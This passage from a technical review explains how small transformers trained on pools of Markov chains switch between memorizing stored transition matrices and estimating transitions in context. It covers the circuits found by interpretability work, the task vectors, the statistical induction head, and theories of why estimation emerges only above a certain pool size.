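With two states, bigram estimation almost never appeared, even with a pool of 2,048 chains. Park and colleagues attribute this to how easily a network can store such small matrices. A two-state matrix has two free probabilities, while a ten-state matrix has 90, so 2,048 two-state chains contain about as many free probabilities as 45 ten-state chains, which is below the standard threshold of 64.

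However, a large pool of two-state chains covers the possible matrices so densely that bigram retrieval averages over many similar chains and makes nearly the same predictions as bigram estimation. After 400 states, the observed transition frequencies typically still have standard errors of around 0.035, and about ten of the 2,048 pool chains match both free probabilities to within one standard error (own arithmetic). The absence of an estimation phase in the largest pools is therefore weaker evidence of memorization than it would be with ten-state chains.

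Lepage and colleagues shifted networks toward estimating transitions in context by relabelling the states. They trained on sequences from a single 30-state chain but applied a new random permutation to the state labels in each sequence. Networks of every width quickly overfitted to that chain when the labels stayed fixed, but with relabelling they predicted new chains about as well as networks trained with a new transition matrix for every sequence.

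One matrix can have up to 30! relabelled versions, or about 2.7 × 10^32, far too many to store separately. A pool of one chain can therefore be enough for a model to learn to estimate transitions in context, if a fixed lookup table of that chain's transition probabilities would be useless on the training data.

### How the input represents states and positions

Each input token, the unit the network receives at one position, normally stands for one state. In another experiment, Park and colleagues used tokens that also identified the last transition. Ten states then require 110 distinct tokens: 100 for the possible transitions and ten for the first state of a sequence, which has no predecessor. With these tokens, the network can collect bigram statistics just by counting.

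In the standard setup, unigram retrieval comes before bigram retrieval even though it has a higher training loss. Park and colleagues suspect that the network learns bigram retrieval more slowly because it first has to form an attention pattern that connects each state with the one before it. The unigram retrieval phase disappeared in an experiment with new tokens that make this step unnecessary without changing the chains or the best possible prediction, which supports their explanation.

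The choice of position encoding affects the same step. Their standard network uses rotary encoding, in which attention scores depend on the distance between two positions, so a network that learns to look one position back at one point in the sequence can do so everywhere. The alternative, learned position vectors, gives each position its own trainable vector, which makes such a precise rule harder to learn.

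With learned vectors, unigram retrieval lasted longer, and the smallest pool that led to bigram estimation rose from 64 to 256 chains. A network trained on 128 chains used unigram retrieval for a long time before either bigram method appeared. When bigram estimation emerged, the error changed little on pool chains but much more on new chains, so the training loss alone would have given little sign of the switch.

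### Depth

Gibson and colleagues varied the architecture and the data and found four phases, one for each predictor, in every case except a single-layer network, which showed both unigram phases but neither bigram phase.

Computing bigram statistics requires moving information between positions twice. A single attention layer can find earlier occurrences of the current state, but the vectors at those positions don't contain the state that followed. It can also attend to the following positions, but it can't select the right ones because their vectors don't contain the preceding state. In a two-layer network, the first attention layer can add the previous state to each position, and the second can then collect the resulting pairs. If each input token already encodes the last transition, one layer should be enough in principle.

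Two layers can also combine the pairs in more than one way. Gibson and colleagues forced the second attention layer to weight all positions equally, so it could not select the occurrences that matter for the current state. All four phases still appeared when the width was about the square of the number of states (100 for ten states), which is enough for a vector to hold a whole transition matrix. Greater width can therefore help estimation as well as retrieval when the usual mechanism for estimation is unavailable.

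### Context length at test time

Most of these comparisons use a fixed context length at test time. Park and colleagues varied the length and found that the same trained network can resemble different predictors in short and long contexts.

In networks trained for long enough on 16 or 32 chains, the error on new chains rose and then fell as the context grew. Park and colleagues call this "early ascent", a term from earlier work in which a few examples made predictions worse before further examples improved them. They attribute the rise to bigram retrieval, which selects a stored chain that matches the new one poorly. In longer contexts, the output moves towards unigram estimation and the error falls.

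If the switch depended only on context length, it would also occur on pool chains, where it would replace nearly correct transition probabilities with state frequencies and increase the error. But in the network trained on 16 chains, the error on pool chains kept falling as the context grew. The switch must also depend on something else, perhaps how well any stored chain fits the sequence.

Park and colleagues also shuffled the states in the context, which keeps their frequencies but destroys their order, and measured the prediction error against the original chain. As the context grew, the error fell, then levelled off and rose slightly. They compare this with language models that benefit from a few examples with incorrect labels but gain little from more of them. In their account, the network uses unigram retrieval when the context is short, and shuffling does not affect this method. When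 the context is long, the network uses bigram estimation and learns the wrong transitions from the shuffled states.

The second half of this explanation is sound. In a shuffled sequence, every state has roughly the same mix of successors, so bigram estimation can recover little more than the state frequencies. The first half is less convincing because the reported result is for new chains, and the pool contains no correct chain to retrieve for them. Unigram retrieval would more easily explain an early improvement on pool chains.

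### Chains from a different distribution

Park and colleagues tested trained networks outside the standard test's Dirichlet distribution by giving them the repeating sequence 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 and having them continue it with the most probable next state at each step. A chain with such nearly deterministic transitions would almost never arise in training. The chance that one state has at least 99 percent of the probability in a ten-state Dirichlet(1) row is about 10^-17 (own arithmetic).

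In the bigram estimation phase, the network continued the pattern with 100 percent accuracy. The counting formula predicts this, since after 100 repetitions it gives the correct next state a probability of about 0.92. In the unigram estimation phase, the network's predictions did not depend on the last state, so it could not follow the pattern. After further training, once bigram retrieval had taken over, the network followed the pool chain with the most similar transitions, and its accuracy fell to one third.

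This test scores only the most probable state, so it can miss errors in the probabilities themselves. Lepage and colleagues measured the loss instead. They trained on chains with 30 states and Dirichlet parameter 0.1, then tested on chains with other numbers of states and other parameters. Their standard network did well near the training parameter, but its loss rose considerably as the parameter grew and the rows became less sparse.

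Some of that increase would occur even with perfect estimation. A Bayesian predictor tuned to Dirichlet(0.1) adds only 0.1 to each count, so on less sparse chains it gives too little probability to transitions it has not yet seen. On 30-state Dirichlet(1) chains, after 33 visits to the current state, this raises the loss by about 0.23 nats per prediction compared with adding 1 (own arithmetic). A higher loss on such chains is therefore not enough to show that the network has stopped estimating.

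The standard network also did worse on chains with fewer than 30 states, but the prior explains much less here. With ten states and 1,000 positions, the counting formula for 30 states would lose only about 0.02 nats by reserving probability for the 20 absent states. The standard network cannot process chains with more than 30 states because it has no input vectors for the extra states.

To remove this restriction, Lepage and colleagues gave the states new random orthogonal vectors in every sequence. At first, the network no longer formed attention heads that match earlier occurrences of the current state. It formed them after the researchers added empty dimensions to each vector, enlarged the network to four layers with two heads, and trained it for 20,000 steps. This network performed only slightly worse than the counting formula, even on chains with more than twice as many states as in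 training. It was slightly worse than the standard network near the training parameter, but its loss rose less at larger values of that parameter. Giving the standard network the same larger configuration did not improve it, so the state vectors are a more likely cause of the difference than the additional layers or training.

Phases are also harder to identify on sparse chains. When Gibson and colleagues trained a network on such chains, its training loss indicated bigram retrieval, but its output did not closely match the bigram retrieval predictor. They think this is probably because the score they use to compare a network's output with each predictor gives half its weight to new chains, on which ideal retrieval can make extreme predictions. A poor match on sparse chains therefore does not rule out retrieval on the pool chains.

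## How does the network carry out retrieval and estimation?

Gibson and colleagues found a circuit for each of the four predictors, meaning a small set of connections that is enough to reproduce the network's output. In the two unigram circuits, the first attention layer averages the states. In the two bigram circuits, the first layer attaches the previous state to each position, and the second attention layer then either selects some of the resulting pairs or averages them all.

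### Finding the circuits

Every block adds its output to the residual stream, so the input to a later block is a sum of separate contributions. Gibson and colleagues treated each contribution as a connection between two parts of the network. They counted connections to an attention layer's queries, keys and values separately, because one contribution may affect where the layer attends while another affects what it collects there. Counted this way, the two-layer network has 23 connections.

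The importance of a connection is the KL divergence between the network's original predictions and its predictions when the vector passing along that connection is replaced with its average over 512 sequences. This replacement removes anything specific to one sequence. The connections whose importance exceeded a fixed threshold formed a draft circuit.

Removing connections one at a time can miss paths that substitute for each other, so Gibson and colleagues then removed every connection outside each draft circuit at once and tried adding or dropping single connections. This changed three of the four drafts by one or two connections. The estimation circuits come from a network trained on 1,024 chains and the retrieval circuits from one trained on 32.

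| Predictor | First attention layer | First MLP | Second attention layer | Second MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram estimation | Averages all states | Turns frequencies into a prediction | Not needed | Not needed |
| Unigram retrieval | Averages all states | Combines frequencies with the current state | Minor role | Completes the lookup |
| Bigram estimation | Copies the previous state | Recodes each pair | Averages what followed the current state | Turns frequencies into a prediction |
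| Bigram retrieval | Copies the previous state | Encodes each pair | Averages all pair codes | Looks up the prediction |

### The unigram circuits

For the earlier example sequence AABAAAB, the first attention layer in both unigram circuits gives all seven positions about the same weight, so its output represents the state frequencies, 5/7 for A and 2/7 for B. For unigram estimation, the first MLP converts these frequencies directly into scores for the next state. The connections that carry the current state have almost no effect on the result, which is consistent with the formula.

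In unigram retrieval, the first MLP receives the current state together with the frequencies, and both MLPs help look up the stored transition probabilities. The second MLP is probably helpful but not essential, since single-layer networks also showed a unigram retrieval phase.

### One sequence through the estimation circuit

The table follows AABAAAB through the bigram circuits, with idealized attention weights for the prediction at position 7.

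| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | A | A | B | A | A | A | B |
| Previous state, added by layer 1 | – | A | A | B | A | A | A |
| Layer 2 weight, estimation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 2 weight, retrieval | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 |

In the first layer, each position attends to the one before it and stores that position's state in separate directions of the residual stream. In the second layer, position 7, which holds the current state B, attends to positions whose stored previous state is also B. Only position 4 matches, so the layer copies the state there, A, and the last MLP turns the result into scores. If B had occurred more often, the layer would average the states at all matching positions, which gives the observed transition frequencies out of B. This two-layer mechanism is the statistical induction head,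 and it forms abruptly during training.

A perfect match would predict A with certainty here, while the counting formula gives A only 0.667. Real attention is less selective. In the simplified version of the circuit that Gibson and colleagues analyse, a match raises the attention score by an amount β. If m of n positions match, their combined share of the attention is

$$\frac{m\,e^{\beta}}{m\,e^{\beta}+n-m}.$$

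With β = 5 and 256 positions, a single match receives 37 percent of the attention, and 25 matches together receive 94 percent (own arithmetic). The prediction therefore depends partly on the overall state frequencies until enough matches accumulate. This roughly substitutes for the smoothing in the counting formula, which starts from a uniform guess rather than from the state frequencies.

The traced circuit differs from the usual description of an induction head in that its second layer mostly compares the outputs of the first MLP, not the state vectors. Gibson and colleagues suggest that the MLP may clean up or recode the pairs before the comparison. The networks of Edelman and colleagues learned bigram estimation without any MLPs, so the mechanism does not depend on this step.

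### One sequence through the retrieval circuit

The retrieval circuit also begins by copying the previous state. The first MLP then converts each pair of neighbouring states into a vector λ, the second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence, and the second MLP combines the average with the current state:

$$\varphi_n=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i),\qquad \hat p_n=\psi(s_n,\varphi_n)$$

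The average φ is the task vector, and ψ is the computation in the second MLP. This MLP receives the current state through a separate connection from the first MLP. Retrieval needs that connection, but Gibson and colleagues could remove it from the estimation circuit, where the second attention layer has already used the current state to select what to collect.

An average over pairs can identify a chain because the logarithm of a sequence's likelihood is a sum over its transitions. With the two chains of the earlier example, a task vector with a single number is enough (own arithmetic). Let λ be the logarithm of a transition's probability under chain 1 divided by its probability under chain 2:

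| Transition | Probability under chain 1 | Probability under chain 2 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.811 |
| A to B | 0.1 | 0.6 | −1.792 |
| B to A | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.405 |
| B to B | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.134 |

Over the six transitions of AABAAAB, these values sum to −0.745, an average of −0.124. The sum gives chain 1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^0.745) = 0.322, as in the earlier calculation, so the second MLP could use it to make the same prediction. To work from the average, the MLP would also need some indication of the sequence length, because an average of −0.124 is weak evidence after six transitions but overwhelming evidence after 600.

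The example shows that encoding pairs, averaging the codes and decoding the average can reproduce bigram retrieval exactly, but a trained network may use other values for λ.

The traced circuit is also less complete for networks trained on 64 or 128 chains, where Gibson and colleagues had to include many more connections to recover the performance of bigram retrieval. They think these networks keep the same basic structure but have more dependencies between blocks.

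### Why the pair code must be nonlinear

Attention by itself can only add vectors for the two states in a pair, which gives a code of the form f(previous state) + g(current state). The average of this code over a sequence is the average of f plus the average of g. Each of these depends only on how often the states occur, so averaging loses the information about which state followed which.

The sequences AABAAAB and AAAAABB contain different transitions, but in both, five of the six pairs begin with A and four end with A. Any additive code, which sums separate contributions from the two states in a pair, therefore has the same average for both sequences. A code that also marks the pair BB distinguishes them, because BB occurs once in the second sequence and never in the first. An additive code cannot represent whether a pair is BB, because that depends on the combination of the two states.

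The λ values in the example are not additive either. In an additive code, the values for AA and BB would have the same sum as those for AB and BA, but the two sums are 0.677 and −1.387. Bigram retrieval therefore needs the first MLP, the only nonlinear step between copying the previous state and averaging. An induction head can work with an additive code because it selects the relevant pairs before it averages them.

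### What the attention patterns show

Gibson and colleagues used three kinds of measurement to follow these circuits across pool sizes and training times:

- The previous-state score is the average attention weight that each position gives to the one before it. It is 1 if the layer attends only to that position and about 0.02 if it attends evenly over sequences of 256 states (own arithmetic).
- The induction score is the total weight on positions that follow an earlier occurrence of the current state. Even attention already gives about 0.1 with ten states, because roughly a tenth of all positions qualify.
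- The effective number of attended positions is e^H, where H is the entropy of the attention weights. It equals the sequence length for even attention and 1 for attention to a single position.

In both unigram phases, the first layer attends to most of the sequence and has a low previous-state score, which rises sharply at the start of either bigram phase. The two bigram phases differ in the second layer, which has a high induction score during estimation and attends broadly during retrieval. These measurements cannot distinguish unigram retrieval from unigram estimation, because the two have the same attention and differ in the MLPs.

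Park and colleagues had earlier seen the same sequence of patterns in a network with one attention head per layer and a pool of 64 chains. After 855 steps, when the output resembled bigram estimation, the second layer's attention peaked at the positions an induction head would select. After about 110,000 steps, when the output resembled bigram retrieval, the second layer's attention was nearly uniform again. Between phases, the attention maps were close to a weighted average of the maps from the two neighboring phases, which suggests that the network shifts gradually from one circuit to the other. Park and colleagues note that researchers would need to alter the attention experimentally to confirm that these patterns cause the predictions.

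### Swapping task vectors between sequences

Gibson and colleagues did an experiment of this kind on the retrieval circuit. They ran a network on a sequence from one pool chain and saved the output of the second attention layer. They then ran the network on a sequence from another pool chain and replaced that layer's output with the saved one.

If the task vector identifies the chain, swapping the first sequence's task vector into the second should make the network use the first chain's matrix with the second sequence's current state. The network's predictions matched a bigram retrieval formula that combined the two sequences in this way. The result held for pools of 64 and 128 chains, even though the traced circuit is incomplete at those sizes. A similar swap of the first attention layer's output worked for unigram retrieval, so that circuit also has a task vector, built from state frequencies.

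The swap shows that the second MLP gets its information about the chain from the task vector, but not what form that information takes. The result is consistent with a vector that represents which chain in the pool generated the sequence, and also with one that holds a compressed record of the transition frequencies, from which the MLP determines the chain.

### What the task vector encodes

During training, task vectors from different chains become easier to tell apart. Gibson and colleagues projected the vectors into two dimensions and saw diffuse clouds turn into separate clusters, one for each chain. They also estimated how much information the vector carries about the chain's identity. The estimate rose towards the maximum, which is log₂K bits for K chains, or 5 bits for 32 chains.

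The estimate depends on several approximations, including treating the transitions in a sequence as independent draws, although neighbouring transitions share a state. Gibson and colleagues also left out the network trained on 64 chains, for which the estimate fell late in training, and they attribute the fall to the estimation method. An increase in information about the chain would also be compatible with either form of task vector, since transition frequencies also identify the chain.

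To distinguish the two forms, Gibson and colleagues trained linear decoders, each a single matrix that converts the task vector into a prediction. One decoder predicted which pool chain had generated a sequence, and another predicted the transition frequencies in sequences from new chains. For comparison, they also trained two sets of reference vectors with the same pair-averaging design, one to identify chains and the other to record transition frequencies. They scored the network's vector against these references for each purpose. A score of 0 means the network's vector works as well as one trained for that purpose, and a score of 1 means it works only as well as one trained for the other purpose.

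The score for chain identity was below 1 when the pool was small enough for the network's width, while the score for transition frequencies was above 1 at every width and pool size that Gibson and colleagues tested. They conclude that the task vector represents the posterior over the pool chains. The evidence is strongest for small pools. In larger pools, neither score fell below 1, and a linear decoder can miss information that the network's nonlinear MLP can use.

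*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* tests the link to the posterior more directly, in six-layer transformers trained on three chains with six states each. The researchers computed the average internal vector for each chain in long sequences. They then described the network's internal vector at shorter lengths as a weighted mixture of these three averages, plus a component for the current state. As the context grew, the weights closely followed the exact posterior probabilities of the three chains.

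They then set the weights to random values and compared the network's predictions with the corresponding mixture of the three stored chains. The KL divergence from that mixture was 0.23 without the intervention and 0.06 with it. When they assigned the averages to the wrong chains or rotated them, the divergence was between 0.14 and 0.20. The weights therefore influence the prediction roughly as Bayes' rule requires, at least for a very small pool.

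A mixture plus a current-state component described the middle layers well but not the last two. In those two layers, 42 and 51 percent of the variation due to the chain and the current state came from the specific combination of the two. This fits the role of the last MLP in the retrieval circuit, because each row of a stored matrix belongs to one combination of chain and current state.

### Stored matrices in MLP neurons

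If the last MLP looks up stored rows, its weights should contain them. Park and colleagues tested this with the neuron search described earlier. For each of 100 matrix rows, they computed the KL divergence between the row and the closest neuron's output, then averaged the results.

| Pool size | Rows from pool chains | Rows from new chains | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
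| 64 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 2,048 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

An untrained network is a weak baseline here. It scored 0.34, and a uniform guess would have a divergence of about 0.37 from a typical row. All three trained networks did better than the untrained one. Even the network trained on 2,048 chains scored half as much, although its output matched bigram estimation.

The difference between pool chains and new chains is a better test. With a pool of four chains, the difference is clear, and Park and colleagues found that it appeared during training as the network entered the bigram retrieval phase. With 64 chains, it is only 0.02, although the fully trained network's output indicates bigram retrieval. With 2,048 chains, the difference is small, as expected of a network that estimates.

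The weak result for 64 chains may be due to the method, which searches for single neurons. Four chains have 40 rows, so each row could have its own neuron among the MLP's 256. Sixty-four chains have 640 rows, so the network would have to spread them over combinations of neurons, which the search would miss. Park and colleagues found some support for this. They approximated the correct row by adding up the outputs of the most active neurons, weighted by their activity, and needed more neurons as the pool grew.

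### Both methods in one network

A network can contain both retrieval and estimation. In another experiment in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, three common chains generated 90 percent of the training sequences and a larger set of rare chains generated the rest. The researchers then altered the vectors in the middle layers and measured how much of the benefit of context the network lost.

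Suppressing the directions that distinguish the three common chains raised the loss on those chains by 132 percent of what the network normally gains from context, making its predictions worse than with no context. On new chains, the corresponding figure was 13 percent. A second set of directions, at right angles to the first, was found by searching for those that mattered for the rare chains. Suppressing these removed 99.6 percent of the network's gain on new chains but only 2 percent on the common ones. Suppressing random directions had an effect of about 3 percent.

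The effects are clearly selective, but their size is harder to interpret for the second set of directions, because the researchers subtracted more than the whole component, which reverses it instead of just deleting it. The experiment locates the information that estimation uses but does not identify the circuit that computes it. Even so, it suggests that a phase describes which method dominates the output, and that the other may still be present.

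### Estimation with a task vector

The retrieval circuit can also estimate transitions. Gibson and colleagues built a reduced model of it without attention layers, so it cannot form an induction head. One MLP receives each pair of neighbouring states directly, the model averages the resulting vectors, and a second MLP combines the average with the current state.

When trained on a small pool of chains, this model memorized them and did poorly on new ones. With a very large pool and a task vector of at least about 100 numbers, its loss approached that of bigram estimation on both pool chains and new chains. In that case, the second MLP extracts the transition frequencies from the task vector.

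The required size of the vector is about the square of the number of states because the model computes the average before it uses the current state, so the vector must record the successors of all ten states. In a long sequence, this takes 90 independent numbers (own arithmetic). There are 100 pair frequencies, but one is redundant because they sum to 1, and nine more are redundant because the chain enters each state as often as it leaves it. An induction head first uses the current state to select positions, so it only has to pass on ten frequencies.

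With a small pool, the reduced model memorized the chains instead of estimating transitions, even when its task vector was large enough to hold the whole transition matrix. The same circuit can carry out either method, depending on the pool and the size of the vector. The vector's size also limits how many chains the circuit can store.

Broad attention in the second layer therefore does not by itself show that a network has memorized its pool. It is a fairly good sign of memorization in the standard network, because a width of 64 is too small to hold 90 independent frequencies in a simple code. At a width of 100 or more, a network that estimates could have the same attention pattern, as in the uniform-attention experiment described earlier. Determining which method such a network uses requires comparing its predictions on pool chains and new chains, or decoding the task vector.

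## Why does estimation appear only above a certain pool size?

Networks trained on pools larger than a first threshold, K₁*, learn to estimate transitions in context, even though ideal bigram retrieval has the lowest training loss at every pool size in these experiments. Gibson and colleagues attribute this threshold to learning speed. Memorizing takes longer as the pool grows, while the induction head forms after about the same number of training steps for every pool size above K₁*.

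All their networks begin with unigram estimation. With a small pool, the network next learns unigram retrieval, which accounts for so much of the predictable structure that the induction head never forms. With a larger pool, retrieval is still poor when the induction head forms, and the network moves directly from unigram to bigram estimation.

### Locating the threshold

Gibson and colleagues count a network as having reached bigram estimation if its second layer's induction score exceeds 0.45 at some point in 10,000 training steps. Using binary search, they find a critical pool size of about 94 chains, compared with 64 in the coarser search by Park and colleagues.

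The cut-off of 0.45 has some justification. In 16 networks with different random seeds, the highest score during training rose steeply around the threshold pool size, and 0.45 is near the middle of that rise. The lowest loss on new chains fell sharply at the same pool size, so the score tracks an improvement in prediction.

Close to the threshold, the method a network learns depends on its random seed. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on 94 chains, each network with a different seed. Some formed an induction head early, while others had none after 50,000 steps, and few fell in between. All 64 had the same architecture and the same distribution of training data, so a storage limit alone can't explain why they learned different methods.

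### How an early lead slows the other circuit

Gibson and colleagues explain the split with a mixture of two circuits, a and b. Let p_a and p_b be the probabilities that the circuits give to the state that actually comes next, and let g be the share of circuit a in the network's prediction:

$$\hat p = g\,p_a+(1-g)\,p_b,\qquad \text{loss}=-\log\hat p$$

Training changes each quantity in the direction that lowers the loss. Differentiating gives the size of each push, where θ_a and θ_b are the weights of the two circuits:

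$$-\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial g}=\frac{p_a-p_b}{\hat p},\qquad -\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial\theta_a}=\frac{g}{\hat p}\,\frac{\partial p_a}{\partial\theta_a},\qquad -\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial\theta_b}=\frac{1-g}{\hat p}\,\frac{\partial p_b}{\partial\theta_b}$$

The first expression raises the share of whichever circuit currently predicts better. The other two multiply each circuit's gradient by its share, so a circuit with a small share learns slowly and an early lead grows.

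For example, suppose retrieval gives the next state a probability of 0.2 and the unfinished estimation circuit gives it 0.12. With equal shares, the estimation circuit's gradient is multiplied by 0.5/0.16, or about 3.1. When retrieval's share rises to 0.9, the multiplier falls to 0.1/0.192, or about 0.5, so the estimation circuit learns at a sixth of its former rate (my calculation).

If the shares adjust faster than the circuits develop, the circuit that is ahead early can dominate even when the other would predict better after full training. The induction head is especially disadvantaged because it barely improves the predictions until both of its attention layers are partly in place. Because the head forms abruptly, the threshold is also sharp, and a network that hasn't formed the head in time gains almost nothing from it.

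The mixture is an intuitive model that Gibson and colleagues did not derive from the transformer. It assumes that the two circuits have separate weights, but both use the first attention layer. Unigram retrieval uses it to average the sequence, and the induction head uses it to copy the previous state. With one attention head per layer, progress on one circuit can directly undo progress on the other, and the formula does not include this interference.

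*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a different in-context task in which competing strategies also help each other form. The induction head and bigram retrieval could plausibly help each other similarly, since both need the first layer to copy the previous state.

### Changing the speed of each circuit

If learning speed sets the threshold, slowing one circuit or speeding up the other should move it. Gibson and colleagues tried both, with four random seeds per experiment.

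In the first experiment, they slowed the learning of the induction head. They reduced the gradient through the first layer's attention to the previous position by a factor of ten, without changing how the network computes its predictions. They also trained for ten times as many steps to allow for the slower learning. The threshold pool size roughly doubled. The modified network could store and compute exactly as much as before, so the shift must come from the course of training.

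The second experiment sped up memorization by giving the network the identity of the chain that had generated each sequence. The network learned a vector for every chain in the pool, and the second MLP received the correct chain's vector as an extra input. The threshold rose roughly tenfold, which would put it at around 900 chains.

The second result is larger but harder to interpret, because giving the network the chain's identity makes retrieval both more accurate and faster to learn, and either change could raise the threshold. Unigram retrieval normally gets worse as the pool grows, but a network that receives the chain's identity can retrieve the right transitions from any pool it can store.

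Gibson and colleagues checked whether each intervention affected only its target, using networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Supplying the chain's identity sped up retrieval in small pools and did not affect how long the induction head took to form in very large ones. Reducing the gradient delayed the induction head without slowing retrieval. These checks confirm that the interventions changed speed as intended, but they don't separate speed from accuracy in the second experiment.

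The same difficulty applies to the ordinary threshold, because a larger pool both slows memorization and makes unigram retrieval less accurate. The gradient experiment is good evidence that memorization speed matters, but the lower accuracy may also contribute.

### The earlier result on items and labels

The explanation comes from a simpler task. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) uses a pool of K items, each a random vector of 63 numbers with a fixed random label, +1 or −1. Each sequence contains 100 labeled items from the pool, followed by a repeat of one of them without its label, and the network must predict the missing label. The network can memorize the label of every item in the pool, or it can find the earlier copy in the sequence and use its label.

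Testing a network on new items that have a copy in the sequence shows whether it can copy, and testing it on pool items that have no copy there shows whether it has memorized them. A network with one attention layer and an MLP memorized when the pool held far fewer than about 10,000 items and copied when it held far more.

To explain the switch, Nguyen and Reddy analysed a reduced model in which the MLP sees only the final item and memorizes its label, the attention layer only copies, and the two scores add up. Two numbers describe the attention layer: β, the strength with which it matches identical items, and w, the weight it gives to the label it finds. Early in training they change at the rates

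$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{L}\bigl(e^{\beta}-c_2w\bigr),\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{L}\,w\,e^{\beta}.$$

L is the number of labelled items in the sequence. The factor c₁ is the average probability that the MLP alone gives to the wrong label, and c₂ is another quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on the MLP. c₁ starts at 1/2 and falls towards zero as the MLP memorizes the pool. Memorization thus slows both parts of the copying circuit. The attention layer barely affects memorization at first, because it contributes almost nothing to the prediction until copying forms.

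Copying forms only if enough learning takes place before c₁ reaches zero. Nguyen and Reddy derive the condition

$$2\int_0^\infty c_1(t)\,dt\;>\;\sqrt{2\pi}\,L\,e^{-\beta_0},$$

where β₀ is the initial value of β. The right side is the time that copying would take without any memorization. The left side measures how long the MLP takes to memorize the pool. The time during which it still makes many errors counts most, because the copying circuit learns fastest then.

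No existing theory gives the left side, so Nguyen and Reddy measured it by training the MLP alone on 500 to 50,000 items. The left side grew roughly as K^0.7. Setting the two sides equal then predicts that the threshold grows with sequence length as L^(1/0.7), or about L^1.43. The exponent measured in the full one-layer transformer was 1.41, which is impressively close given that the prediction came from networks without attention. At the measured exponent, doubling the sequence length multiplies the threshold by about 2.7 (own arithmetic).

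The same condition distinguishes a limit on how fast the MLP memorizes from a limit on how much it can memorize. If the MLP could never memorize the whole pool, c₁ would stay above zero, the integral would be infinite, and copying would always form eventually. But the MLP could memorize pools of up to 10,000 items almost perfectly, so limited capacity does not explain a threshold of about that size. Nguyen and Reddy leave open whether capacity matters in other networks.

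Their theory also explains why some networks learn to copy and others do not. The time copying takes to form depends exponentially on β₀, so small differences in the initial weights can decide whether it forms before memorization is complete. In about 250 runs near the threshold, networks learned to copy either fairly early or not at all within 450,000 steps.

The circuit that forms first slows the other but does not stop it. In the reduced model, copying shrinks the remaining error by a factor of e^(−w), so memorization continues much more slowly. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found that memorization continues in linear regression too. Above the task threshold, networks moved closer to both the memorizing solution and the general one over 100,000 steps, whereas Raventós and colleagues had reported movement only towards the general one.

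### How much of this applies to Markov chains?

Markov-chain networks show the same sharp threshold and the same split between random seeds, and the threshold moves when the speed of the induction head changes. However, there is no reason to expect an exponent of exactly 0.7 for chains, because the explanation of Gibson and colleagues requires memorization to slow as the pool grows but doesn't depend on a particular rate. An item in the earlier task has one label to memorize, while a ten-state chain has 90 free probabilities that the network must learn from noisy samples.

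The assumption of independent circuits is also weaker for chains. In the item task, the MLP can memorize without using the context, but retrieving a chain depends on the context and uses the same attention layers as estimation. Nguyen and Reddy caution that larger models may contain many sub-circuits and that natural tasks may not clearly separate memorization from generalization.

The competition also fits Park and colleagues' suggestion that wider networks need larger pools because they learn retrieval sooner. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that batch size and context size predict when induction heads form, regardless of model size. If the same holds in these small networks, extra width would not make the induction head form sooner to offset the earlier learning of retrieval.

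### Why the induction head forms suddenly

Gibson and colleagues developed a separate theory of when the induction head appears. They assumed an infinite pool, where every sequence comes from a new chain, so the network has nothing to memorize. They simplified the transformer by removing the first MLP and replacing the second with a weighted average of four predictions. Since no state differs systematically from any other, most of the remaining weights reduce to a few numbers.

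One of the four predictions repeats the last state, and training quickly reduces its share to zero. The other three are averages over the sequence. At first both attention layers attend evenly, so all three give the state frequencies. The network is then at the unigram estimation plateau, and only two attention parameters matter for leaving it:

- δ sets how strongly the first layer prefers the previous position. The attention from position i to position i − 1 is e^δ/(e^δ + i − 1).
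- β sets how strongly the second layer prefers positions where the first layer has stored the current state. The attention to a position is proportional to e^(βx), where x is the share of that position's first-layer attention that falls on occurrences of the current state.

When β and δ are both large, the two layers form an induction head. When both are zero, training appears to face an obstacle, because storing the previous state is useless if the second layer doesn't look for it, and looking for it is useless if the first layer has stored only an average. In a rough calculation, the loss depends only on the product βδ, so its slope is zero when both parameters are zero. The loss also falls equally whether both become positive or both become negative, but only the positive direction leads to an induction head.

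A more careful calculation shows a weak upward bias on each parameter. The bias on δ exists because a random chain is slightly more likely to be in the same state two steps later than the state's overall frequency would imply. With ten states, the average chance is 10.8 percent instead of 10 percent (own arithmetic). Attending to the previous position therefore slightly improves the prediction that comes directly from the first layer. The finished induction head does not use that prediction, but this improvement provides most of the initial push on δ.

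The bias on β comes from the even averages in the first layer. The average stored at position i includes the state at position i − 1 with weight 1/i. If the state at position i often follows the current state, the current state is slightly over-represented in that average. Matching on the averages therefore gives a little extra weight to states that tend to come next. Over the whole sequence, these 1/i contributions add up to the harmonic number H_L = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/L, which is about ln L + 0.58.

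Near the plateau, the growth rates are approximately

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx\frac{I\,H_L}{3L},\qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt}\approx\frac{F}{3L},\qquad F=\frac{C-1}{C^2+C}.$$

F is about 0.08 for ten states. The constant I depends on the chains' transition probabilities. Gibson and colleagues prove that it is positive for every chain whose next state depends on the current one. For these ten-state chains, it is also roughly 0.08 (own estimate). In sequences of 1,024 states, β therefore grows about seven times as fast as δ.

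Both parameters grow slowly and steadily until they reach about 1. The exponentials in the attention formula then dominate, each layer's attention sharpens quickly, and the loss drops. Leaving the plateau therefore doesn't require a rare random fluctuation, which explains why the network forms an induction head so reliably when it has no pool to memorize.

Gibson and colleagues tested the theory by redrawing the second-to-last state of each sequence, which removes the bias on δ. Without this bias, δ should grow only through its interaction with β, in proportion to the square of training time, while β should still grow linearly. Simulations of the simplified network matched both predictions.

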